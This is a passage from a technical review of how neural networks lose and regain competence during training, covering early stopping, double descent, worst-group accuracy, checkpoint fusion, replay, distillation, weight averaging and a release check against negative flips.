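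Stopping between the two epochs only splits the loss between the two groups. If both accuracies change in straight lines, the model at epoch 60 gets 85% of the large group and 72.5% of the small group right, for an average of 84.4%. Stopping early enough to keep one more point of accuracy in the small group lowers accuracy in the large group by 0.4 points. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if the small group were its untreated patients.

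The choice gets harder with many regions, because at almost any epoch some regions have already peaked and others have not. The problem arises because early stopping has to return a single checkpoint. A developer who saved the checkpoints from both epochs in the example has good weights for each group and could try to combine them.

### Double descent and the second low point

When test error falls, rises and falls again, a patience rule may stop training too soon. Stephenson and Lee point out that developers usually set a fairly short patience, so training will probably end after the first descent and before the second.

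Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain the pattern as the sum of several simpler curves. They start with a linear model that has many more training examples than features and give each feature its own learning rate. After *t* updates, feature *i* contributes approximately this much to the expected squared error on new data:

***U*ᵢ(*t*) = *A*ᵢ *r*ᵢ² + *V* (1 − *r*ᵢ)²**,  with *r*ᵢ = (1 − ηᵢ *c*ᵢ)ᵗ.

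Here *r*ᵢ is the share of the feature that the model has not yet learned, which falls from 1 towards 0. *A*ᵢ is the error from ignoring the feature, and *V* is the error from fitting all the noise that the training labels add to it. ηᵢ is the learning rate and *c*ᵢ is the feature's variance. The first term (bias) shrinks as the model learns the feature, while the second (variance) grows as it fits the noise. Their sum is U-shaped and reaches its minimum sooner when ηᵢ*c*ᵢ is larger.

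If two features have very different variances, their curves reach their low points at different times, and the total can have two low points. Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate this with two features that matter equally (*A* = 2.25) but have variances of 1 and 0.0225. Both have a learning rate of 0.05. Setting *V* to 2 gives:

| Updates | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
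| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A patience rule would probably stop training near update 16. Total error is lower at update 670, but by then the error from the fast feature is nearly twice what it was at update 16. Total error reaches its minimum long after the fast feature's error does, so even stopping at the best time for the total is too late for that feature.

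The remedy is to make the curves reach their low points at the same time. Raising the slow feature's learning rate to about 2.2 moves its low point forward to update 15, when the total error is 2.12. That is almost a third lower than the lowest total error early stopping can achieve with equal learning rates.

Real networks don't have a separate learning rate for each feature, so Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted the rates of whole layers. They used CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomly made wrong. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer was learning faster than the others. Lowering that layer's learning rate removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error that early stopping could reach. In ResNet-18, lowering the rate for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent.

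Changing the learning rates of individual layers makes early stopping better on average, but it may not help a region that is getting worse. Layers don't correspond to regions, so changing their learning rates won't necessarily make two groups of images peak at the same epoch. The experiments measured only overall test error.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) reach a similar explanation in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, using a linear model that learns some features 100 times faster than others. As the model overfits the fast features, it begins to fit the slow ones, which causes the second descent. They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. With a moderate penalty, the model never learned the slow features, and its error fell and then rose. With a weak penalty, it learned both kinds and showed double descent. ResNet-18 behaved similarly on CIFAR-10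 with 15% wrong labels. A single fall and rise may therefore mean that the settings kept the model from learning something useful later.

### How much label noise makes early stopping fail

Stephenson and Lee also assume that some informative features are slow to learn, and that label noise mainly affects the fast ones. Their model predicts that double descent requires a minimum amount of noise. It also predicts that above a second, higher threshold, the first low point is the better one. They tested this by making up to 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels wrong. For a ResNet-18 of standard width, they found:

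| Wrong training labels | Double descent? | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.5% | no | at the end |
| 2.5–5% | yes, though barely visible at 2.5% | at the end |
| 10% | yes | at the first low point |

Stopping at the first low point is therefore a mistake only in the middle band of noise levels. In a wider network, this band extended to 7.5%. Narrow networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

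Results on CIFAR-100 are compatible with an upper threshold, although it may be higher for that dataset. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at epoch 190 with 10% of labels wrong at random and at epoch 17 with 20% wrong, but they treat these as two separate set-ups. Stern and colleagues' run with 20% wrong labels also reached its best accuracy before training ended.

Real datasets can easily fall in or near the middle band, as the estimate for ImageNet's labels suggests. But the thresholds come from random errors in CIFAR-10, and human errors are often less random, so a developer can't just look up a dataset's error rate in this table to find its band.

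Stephenson and Lee tested their explanation in two more ways. First, they kept only the 100 largest principal components of the training images. The double descent disappeared but accuracy got worse, as we would expect if the discarded components held useful features that networks learn slowly. Second, they took networks from different epochs and replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of what that layer would learn if its training continued to the end. This also removed the double descent, and it lowered test error whenever some labels were wrong. When labels are noisy, finishing the last layer's training may therefore work better than stopping the whole network's training early.

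### Stopping on worst-group accuracy

If the developer has group labels, the stopping rule can track worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group the model handles worst. In the two-group example, the large group is the worst at first, at 80%. If both accuracies change linearly, they meet near epoch 31 at about 81.4%, and worst-group accuracy falls from then on. Compared with epoch 100, stopping there leaves accuracy 21 points higher on the small group but 7 points lower on average.

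Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested early stopping on three datasets in which a shortcut usually gives the right answer:

- **Waterbirds** has photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most water birds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.
- **CelebA** has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
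- **MultiNLI** has pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

They compared ordinary training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which gives more weight to groups with a high current loss. They trained each model either until it fitted the training data almost perfectly or for a small, fixed number of epochs:

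| Dataset and method | Worst group, short training | Worst group, full training | Average, short training | Average, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 6.7% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 86.0% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 97.4% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 25.0% | 41.1% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 88.3% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 66.0% | 65.7% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
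| MultiNLI, group DRO | 77.7% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 82.0% |

Stopping early helped group DRO on all three datasets. With ordinary training, it made no real difference on MultiNLI and made accuracy on the worst group much lower on the other two.

### Groups that lost accuracy and groups the model never learned

The CelebA result for group DRO is a large hidden regional loss. After short training, the model got at least 88.3% right in every group, because that was its accuracy on the worst one. After full training, it got only 41.1% right in some group. Whichever group that was, its accuracy had fallen by at least 47 points while the average rose by 2.9. Sampling error on the worst group is only about 2 to 4 points. By the same reasoning, some group lost at least 9 points on Waterbirds and at least 11 on MultiNLI. (These comparisons assume that the short and full runs, which used the same settings,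 would have gone through similar stages.)

Group DRO loses its effect once the network fits the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and none needs extra weight. The fully trained CelebA model had 100% training accuracy in every group, but its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%. The briefly trained model scored 85.1% on its worst training group and 88.3% on its worst test group. This suggests the network first learned something general about the rare group and later replaced it with memorised details of individual images. Sagawa and colleagues also got good results from a much stronger weight decay penalty, which prevented a perfect fit without cutting training short.

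In ordinary training on Waterbirds, a model stopped early has not yet learned its worst group. After short training, it got only 7.1% of that group's training images right, and longer training raised the group's test accuracy from 6.7% to 60.0%. Most of the errors that remain after full training are on birds that the earlier model also got wrong, so stopping sooner could not have prevented those errors.

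A stopping rule can only choose among the checkpoints that training produces. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the epoch and the strength of weight decay by worst-group validation accuracy, ordinary training reached only 63.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 47.8% on the worst CelebA group. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

Worst-group accuracy can also rise while another group collapses. Suppose a model's accuracy on one group rises slowly from 40% to 45% while its accuracy on a second group falls from 95% to 50%. The first group is still the worst, so worst-group accuracy rises, and an early-stopping rule based on it lets training continue. To catch the second group's loss, the developer has to compare each group's accuracy with its own earlier peak, while allowing for the chance variation that inflates measured peaks.

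### How training methods change the best stopping time

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tracked worst-group accuracy throughout training on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, where the model must label online comments as toxic or not. It tested ordinary training, group DRO and two simple ways to balance the groups. These were reweighting, which draws examples from small groups more often, and subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

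With reweighting and group DRO, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell, while with subsampling it was steadier over long training. On Waterbirds, where training lasted 360 epochs, the best checkpoints came at epoch 3 for group reweighting, epoch 6 for group DRO, and around epoch 175 for group subsampling.

They also measured how much worst-group accuracy depends on the way the developer chooses a model. These figures are averages over the four datasets:

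| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Change if chosen by average accuracy | Change without early stopping or strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | −15.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | −17.2 points | −12.0 points |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | −10.4 points | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | −14.9 points | −10.3 points |

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues explain the difference between reweighting and subsampling with a result for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training without a penalty leads to the same boundary however the developer weights the examples. Reweighting then affects only the path to that boundary, so it can help only if the developer stops training before reaching it. Subsampling also changes the final boundary, because it removes examples that would have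 determined its position. They have no proof that deep networks behave this way, but the last column of the table is consistent with it.

Subsampling provides this stability but discards data. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 images from each of four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 images. It still matched the other methods there, which may mean the benchmark is easier than most real problems.

The results also depend on tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, including different learning rates and batch sizes, and ordinary training reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. A group that seems impossible to learn under some settings may therefore be learnable under others.

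### The costs of group-aware stopping

Stopping on worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation set, even when the training method doesn't use them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe a method that trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The training uses no group labels. But when they also chose the settings without group labels, by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy collapsed. Two earlier methods that also train without group labels did no better:

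| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

Choosing by the average typically led to more epochs and weaker weight decay. These differences therefore come from several settings, and the share due to stopping time is unknown.

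Labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling all the training data, and a small one may be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth, 119 images, and their method still reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group. With a twentieth, it reached only 76.0%. A twentieth is about 60 images for four groups, or 15 per group on average. At 85% accuracy, an estimate from 15 images has a standard error of 9 points, so the rule may well pick an epoch whose worst group scored well by chance. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set is 993 images, and using the smaller set did no harm.

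A rule can allow for this noise by ignoring small drops. Garg and colleagues do so in their 2026 method, which repeatedly splits a classifier into branches for easy and hard examples. It requires no group labels, because the branch to which the model sends a validation example serves as its group. After each split, the method compares the accuracy of the worst such group with the best value so far, *p*. It keeps the new split if the drop is no larger than

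**1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]**,

where *n* is the number of examples in the worst group. If the best value was 90% and the worst group has 100 examples, the method tolerates a drop of up to 5.9 points.

Garg and colleagues use this rule to decide how many times to split the classifier, up to three levels, not how many epochs to train. A developer could apply the same tolerance to epochs, but their results don't show how well that would work. They also warn that accuracy on the inferred groups can collapse before accuracy on the true groups does, which would stop the process too soon. A rule that allows a 5.9-point drop will also miss a real loss of that size.

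The remaining drawback is lower accuracy elsewhere. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, group DRO with worst-group selection had an average accuracy 3.5 points below ordinary training on Waterbirds, 2.0 below on CelebA and 1.4 below on MultiNLI. Those losses are modest compared with the gains of 28, 41 and 11 points on the worst group. They are smaller than the losses in the two-group example because the training method also changed, so the developer wasn't limited to the checkpoints of an ordinary run.

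### Stopping example by example

If regions peak at different times, it might seem natural to give each training example its own stopping time. Yuan and colleagues do this to save computation. Their method follows each training example's loss, *ℓ*, over three consecutive epochs and computes

**Δ² = *ℓ*(*t*) − 2*ℓ*(*t* − 1) + *ℓ*(*t* − 2).**

Δ² measures how much the loss's rate of change has changed. If Δ² is within a small threshold of zero (0.001 on CIFAR), the method counts the example as "mastered" and leaves it out of the next weight update. The method still computes the loss on every example in every epoch, and an example returns to training if its Δ² moves outside that threshold.

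On CIFAR-10, this cut the weight-update computation for ResNet-18 by about 55% with little change in accuracy. Across several networks and training settings, training was on average about 1.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

The criterion doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. An example with a constant loss of 2.5 counts as mastered, although the model is probably getting it wrong. So does an example whose loss rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.20, because Δ² is then zero. A slow, steady rise in loss would therefore not bring an example back into training.

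The network can also forget an example that is left out of training, since updates for other examples still change the weights it depends on. Yuan and colleagues checked for forgetting by following the first 5% of examples that their method removed from training. The network got all of them right at the end, but by then they had returned to training 13 times on average, whereas validation examples are never trained on.

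They also tested the method on CelebA, training a network to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 82.4% compared with 82.5% for ordinary training. But the network identified only 58.9% of the men labelled attractive, compared with 68.2% for ordinary training, and 87.0% of the women, compared with 90.6%. Accuracy on all men was only 0.4 points lower, because the network made fewer mistakes on the other men. The comparison is between two finished models, so it can't show whether the faster one lost those answers during training or never learned them.

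## Ways to keep or recover lost competence

Early stopping returns a single checkpoint, but a developer who saved the others can use several at once and may recover lost answers after training. Other methods change the training so that the model loses less. Most studies of these methods report average accuracy, so it is often unclear whether the model kept its old answers or gained different ones.

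### Knowledge Fusion

Stern and colleagues proposed combining checkpoints in their 2024 paper, partly to show that a trained network's lost knowledge is recoverable. In *Forget Me Not*, Stern and colleagues call the method Knowledge Fusion. It works on a finished training run:

1. Run every saved checkpoint on the validation set and store the probabilities it gives to each class. The final model's probabilities are the starting prediction.
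2. Compute each epoch's forget fraction against the current prediction, and find the epoch *A* where it is largest.
3. Average the probabilities from epochs *A* − 1, *A* and *A* + 1, so that the result depends less on one lucky epoch.
4. Mix this average into the current prediction: **new = (1 − ε) × current + ε × average**. Try every ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.
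5. Cross those three epochs off the list, treat the mix as the current prediction and go back to step 2. Stop when no remaining epoch helps.

Mixing can restore a lost answer without breaking a newly learned one if the final model is unsure about the lost answer and confident about the new one. Suppose the final model gives the right class a probability of 45% on a forgotten image in a two-class problem, and the epochs around *A* give it 90%. With ε = 0.2, the mix gives it 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 90% = 54%, so the answer is right again. On a newly learned image, the final model gives the right class 95% and the earlier epochs give it only 10%. The mix gives it 78%, so that answer stays right.

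The method needs labelled examples to choose the epochs and weights. Stern and colleagues used half of the test images for this and measured accuracy on the other half. They got almost identical results when they instead held out a tenth of the training data to choose the epochs and weights, then retrained on all of the training data with those choices.

Fusion takes more compute to run than a single network, because every chosen checkpoint has to process every input. Using 5% to 10% of the checkpoints gives nearly all the benefit, but in a 200-epoch run that still means running 10 to 20 networks instead of one. The extra compute is small only when the developer trained just the last layers of a pretrained network, since the checkpoints then share all the other layers. In that setting, fusion raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.7% to 65.2%.

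### Distilling the mixture into one network

To avoid running many networks, Stern and colleagues train a new network of the original size to imitate the mixture. This is knowledge distillation, with the mixture as teacher and the new network as student. The student minimises

**α × *T*² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the labels.**

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Before comparing them, the method divides both networks' raw class scores by a temperature *T*, which evens out the probabilities so that the student can learn which wrong classes the teacher rated as plausible. The main results use *T* = 2.5 and α = 0.9, so the teacher's probabilities get much more weight than the labels.

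The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18. The single network uses early stopping, and the independent ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starts. A "swapped" label always replaces a given class with the same wrong class, while a "random" label can be any wrong class.

| Images and wrong training labels | Single network | Fusion | Fusion, distilled | Independent ensemble | Independent, distilled |
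|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 78.9% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% swapped | 67.1% | 74.6% | 75.0% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% swapped | 50.0% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| TinyImageNet, none | 65.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 67.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 20% random | 56.3% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 40% random | 49.8% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 57.6% | 57.2% |

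On clean labels, independent ensembles are the most accurate on both datasets, though they require training and running several networks. Distilled fusion is the second most accurate and takes roughly as much compute as two training runs.

Stern and colleagues say that distilled fusion also beats independent ensembles when labels are noisy. This holds for swapped labels on CIFAR-100, by a wide margin at 40% noise. With random labels on TinyImageNet, however, the independent ensemble wins at both noise levels, even after distillation. The type of error probably matters. If separately trained networks all learn the same swap, they make the same mistake and averaging can't remove it, but a checkpoint from before the network learned the swap may still give the right answer. Random errors differ more from network to network, so averaging cancels more of them.

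Some of the improvement after distillation may not come from the old checkpoints. Earlier work cited by Stern and colleagues found that a student trained only on a single network's predictions can outperform that network, especially when labels are noisy. A comparison with a student trained on the final model alone would help test this, but it is missing.

### What a gain proves

Averaging different models usually improves accuracy, so an improvement from using old checkpoints may not mean that the network had forgotten something useful, although the 2024 paper treats it as a strong sign. Independent ensembles gained 3.3 points on clean CIFAR-100 and 6.6 on TinyImageNet, even though their members were not chosen for retaining knowledge that other models had lost.

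Averaging also corrects answers that fluctuate between right and wrong across epochs, even when the network has lost no competence. For example, if a network has an independent 60% chance of getting an image right at every epoch, a majority vote of 15 checkpoints is right 79% of the time.

A better test compares fusion with other ensembles of checkpoints from the same run. Stern and colleagues tried two. One averages the last epochs, with the same number of checkpoints as fusion, and the other uses several checkpoints spaced evenly throughout training.

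| Images and network | Single network | Last epochs | Equal intervals | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% random wrong labels, ResNet-18 | 65.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT (base) | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
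| ImageNet, ConvNeXt (large) | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, MaxViT (tiny) | 82.5% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Fusion beats the better alternative clearly for ViT and by about a point in the clean ResNet-18 runs. In the other four rows the difference is 0.1 points or less, which is within the standard errors. So choosing epochs by forget fraction often improves little on spacing them out. Where fusion does better, the reason could be its fitted weights, since it tunes the weight of each addition on validation data and the alternatives are plain averages.

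The good results from checkpoints taken at equal intervals are consistent with lost competence, because some of those checkpoints come from mid-training and may still give correct answers that the model later lost. The gain could equally come from greater variety, since these checkpoints differ more from one another than those from the last few epochs, when a low learning rate barely changes the weights.

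It would help to compare fusion with an ensemble of the same number of checkpoints from random epochs, with weights fitted in the same way, and to count the answers that fusion changes. The case for recovery is strong if fusion mostly restores answers that the network had given steadily for many epochs and then lost. If it mostly fixes borderline images, it is ordinary averaging.

Fusion may also fail to repair a damaged region. Step 4 picks ε by average validation accuracy, so a small group regains its lost correct answers only if the same mix doesn't lose more elsewhere. In one fairness test, Stern and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 after reducing most images in half the classes, and a few in the rest, to 8 × 8 pixels. Fusion raised accuracy on normal test images from 80.1% to 81.5%. Accuracy on low-resolution images rose from 52.0% to 53.0%, with a standard error of about half a point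 on each figure. The gap between the two kinds of image stayed at roughly 28 points. A developer who knows which group declined could choose ε to maximise that group's accuracy while limiting the loss elsewhere.

### Sampling from several checkpoints of a language model

Li and colleagues apply a similar idea, called temporal sampling, to language models. They draw complete answers from several checkpoints in turn, starting with the latest, instead of averaging probabilities. With eight checkpoints and 64 answers, each checkpoint supplies eight.

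Their main measure counts a problem as solved if at least one answer is right. If checkpoint *j* solves the problem with probability *r*ⱼ and supplies *k*ⱼ answers, the chance of solving it is

**1 − (1 − *r*₁)^*k*₁ × (1 − *r*₂)^*k*₂ × …**

Suppose one earlier checkpoint solves a problem 20% of the time, while the final model and six other checkpoints solve it 1% of the time. Taking all 64 answers from the final model gives a 47% chance of at least one right answer, while taking eight from each of the eight checkpoints, including the final model, gives a 90% chance.

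Spreading 64 answers over eight checkpoints in this way produced the 19-point gain on the 2024 AIME competition, as well as gains of 13 points on AMC (an easier mathematics competition) and 4 on the 2025 AIME. These gains are useful only to someone who can recognise a right answer among the 64, for example by running tests on a program. When Li and colleagues instead took the most common answer, the gains were 8, 7 and 7 points, in the same order. When a separate 72-billion-weight model chose the answer, they were 7, 8 and 1.

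Variety could again explain part of this. Li and colleagues compared three checkpoints with a mixture of three different models, one of them their own final checkpoint, and the checkpoints scored 4 to 9 points higher in majority voting. But the other two models may have been worse at these problems. Final models from several repeats of the same training would be a fairer control.

Keeping several checkpoints takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so eight checkpoints take up 112. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices, so each checkpoint only has to contain those matrices. Together, eight LoRA checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning also beat the final one on AIME. However, this doesn't produce a single model that answers better on the first attempt,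 which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

### Replaying old tasks

A developer can try to prevent losses by mixing examples of old tasks into the new training data, which researchers call replay. The original data are often unavailable, so Cho and colleagues also tested self-generated replay. A frozen copy of the model from before the update generates questions and answers for each old task from a short description, and the developer adds these to the new training data.

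They replayed four tasks (MMLU, everyday reasoning, arithmetic and yes-or-no reading questions) and measured losses on the four unrelated tasks from their earlier experiments. This separation matters because a model could keep what it rehearses and lose everything else. Qwen3-4B then learned to classify stances in C-STANCE, with five runs per method:

| Training data | Gain on new task, points | Mean change on tasks never replayed, points |
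|---|---|---|
| New task only | about +28 | −4.3 |
| With replay of one old task | about +28 | −4.0 |
| With replay of four old tasks, real examples | about +28 | +0.9 |
| With replay of four old tasks, self-generated | about +28 | +1.1 |

Replaying one task hardly helped, but replaying four also protected tasks that were not replayed. Examples the model generated worked as well as real ones. Replaying a wider set of tasks also helped when three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on medical questions. Replaying all four tasks gave 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% retention on the unreplayed tasks, 3 to 4 points more than replaying the better of two half-sets. Some of the remaining losses are probably noise, since Cho and colleagues do not correct for chance.

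When the number of training examples is fixed, replayed examples take the place of new ones. In a smaller experiment on medical questions, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 new examples with self-generated answers to questions from old tasks. The worst fall on an unreplayed task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on the medical questions also dropped, from 1.17 to 0.49. With real replay examples, the fall was 0.88 and the gain was 0.98. A trade-off is plausible, but these differences are tiny. On 512 questions, 0.68 points is three or four answers, and each figure averages only two runs.

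Reinforcement learning could use a similar method for mastered tasks that have been retired, such as the bug-fixing tasks in *Arctic-SWE*. The training program could bring back a random sample of these tasks at intervals, which would give the model more practice on them and reveal any decline in performance.

### Training on the model's own current answers

Replay protects old tasks by adding them to the data. A developer can also change where the answers to the *new* task come from. Chen and colleagues use the term on-policy for answers that the model itself writes as it trains, as in reinforcement learning. Their results for the two larger models show how much less this cost the other tasks than fine-tuning on a larger model's answers:

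| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: fall on other tasks | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: fall on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
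| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative fall is a small improvement. When the new task was following instructions, fine-tuning improved performance on it more than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning was not better on every measure.

The result is surprising because one might expect fine-tuning to preserve more than reinforcement learning does. Fine-tuning minimises KL(π*, π), where π is the model's distribution over answers and π* is the ideal one. This pushes the model to cover everything in π*, because it heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer the ideal model might give. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model minimises KL(π, π*), which penalises answers the ideal model would rarely give.

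Chen and colleagues compared how well fine-tuning and reinforcement learning preserve old knowledge in a simulation where one bell curve represented the old knowledge and another the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to move, fine-tuning preserved slightly more. It lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve while gaining 0.9 of overlap with the new one, and reinforcement learning lost 0.70 for the same gain. When the model had two curves, one of them already in the old position, fine-tuning still lost 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the spare curve and left the old one largely alone. A language model with many separate abilities is arguably more like the two-curve case, though the simulation is too simple to settle that.

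A developer doesn't need full reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on answers that the model rewrites every epoch also greatly reduced forgetting. Answers written only once, before training, were not enough. This doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues' success with a frozen copy, because that copy wrote examples of the old tasks, where the developer wants to keep the old behaviour.

### Training a replacement that keeps old answers

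Sometimes the developer trains a new network to replace the old one, so there is no shared run to take checkpoints from. Yan and colleagues make the new network imitate the old one most closely where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds this to the usual loss for each training example:

**(α + β if the old model was right, otherwise α) × distance between the two models' outputs.**

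They retrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with α = 1 and β = 5. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Imitating the old model equally everywhere (β = 0) gave a negative flip rate of 3.90%, and imitating it only where it was right (α = 0, β = 1) gave 5.25%. Too large a β was worse than no treatment.

Focal distillation reduced gains, which equal losses plus the change in accuracy, as well as losses. Without treatment, the retrained network lost correct answers on 6.44% of the images and gained them on 6.39%. With focal distillation, it lost 2.35% and gained 2.12%. The new network was mostly a closer copy of the old one, which is harmless when the flips are just training noise but matters more in an upgrade. When Yan and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, the version of the method that compares probabilities cut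 losses from 4.89% to 2.90% of images, but it also cut gains from 9.28% to 6.82%, or about five gains for every four losses prevented.

Ensembles avoided this loss of accuracy. Two separate ensembles, each of 16 ResNet-18 networks, had a negative flip rate of only 1.70% between them. Both were more accurate than a single network, but each requires 16 times the computation.

A later method targets upgrades that add classes. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) argue that new classes reduce the margin between an image's correct class and its nearest rival. They therefore add a constant *k* to the score of every new class during training and remove it when the model is in use. For images of old classes, the network must learn to score the correct class high enough to overcome this addition, which leaves a wider margin once *k* is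 removed. To limit the harm to new classes, the network also learns to imitate two teachers, the old model and an ordinary network trained on all the classes.

They trained the old model on half of ImageNet's classes and the new one on all of them. Their method cut the negative flip rate on the old classes from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the earlier methods they tested reached 7.24% at best. Overall error hardly changed, going from 32.9% to 32.8%. But error on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%, and since each half has the same number of test images, error on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. The method moved errors from the old classes to the new ones, which can't be seen in the overall error rate. That may be the right choice for a product whose users rely on the old classes.

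### Averaging the weights

Averaging weights instead of predictions gives a single model, which takes no extra compute to run. Harmon and colleagues took a weighted average of language models' weights from before and after further training, but this did not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixing in even a little of the earlier model made results worse for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and severely worse for OpenThinker3 7B. OpenThinker 7B improved slightly overall but still lost some answers.

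Small text classifiers gave a much better result. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned a classifier, collected more data, and continued training from the old weights on the old and new data together. Averaging the old and new weights then cut negative flips by up to a factor of three. In all but one of their experiments, some mixture of the two sets of weights reduced negative flips while matching the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on all the data from the original pretrained weights.

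The distance between the models' weights probably explains the difference. A network's output is not a sum of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one unless the two are close together. Each of Schumann and colleagues' training sets had at most 1,500 examples, so their models' weights can't have moved far. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their own models' weights had moved much further, and they note that successful merges often combine eight or more models rather than two.

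Results within one training run are also mixed. When Stern and colleagues averaged the weights of the fusion checkpoints, accuracy was slightly lower than the single network's on clean CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100N, which contains labelling mistakes made by people, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.7%. Merging takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but the developer has to test the merged model as if it were new.

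### A release check

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to decide whether the new model has lost too much to replace the old one. The record of single answers, the noise baselines and the group comparisons are enough to build a check for this. It starts before training, when the developer freezes the test items, the prompts and the scoring rules:

| Frozen items | Compare with | Block the release if |
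|---|---|---|
| Single answers that must not fail | the released model, several samples each | a reliably right answer becomes unreliable |
| A few critical groups | the released model and the group's best past release | the data cannot rule out a fall larger than the tolerance |
| All other known groups | the same | a fall larger than the tolerance recurs on a second set of examples |
| The whole validation set | repeats of the released model | never by itself; losses above the noise limit start a search for regions |

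Developers should not use any of these items for training or replay, or to choose a checkpoint, a fusion weight or a merge. Some of the items should come from tasks that the developers did not try to protect, as in Cho and colleagues' design. People should also check the labels of the must-not-fail items by hand, because a wrong label would block an improvement.

The released model is the main baseline because users rely on its answers, but comparing only with that model can miss gradual losses. If each release is allowed to lose two points on a group, five successive releases could each pass while the group loses ten points in total. To prevent this, the developer can also compare each new model with the past release that did best on that group, measuring that release again on the current items so that an old lucky score doesn't set the standard.

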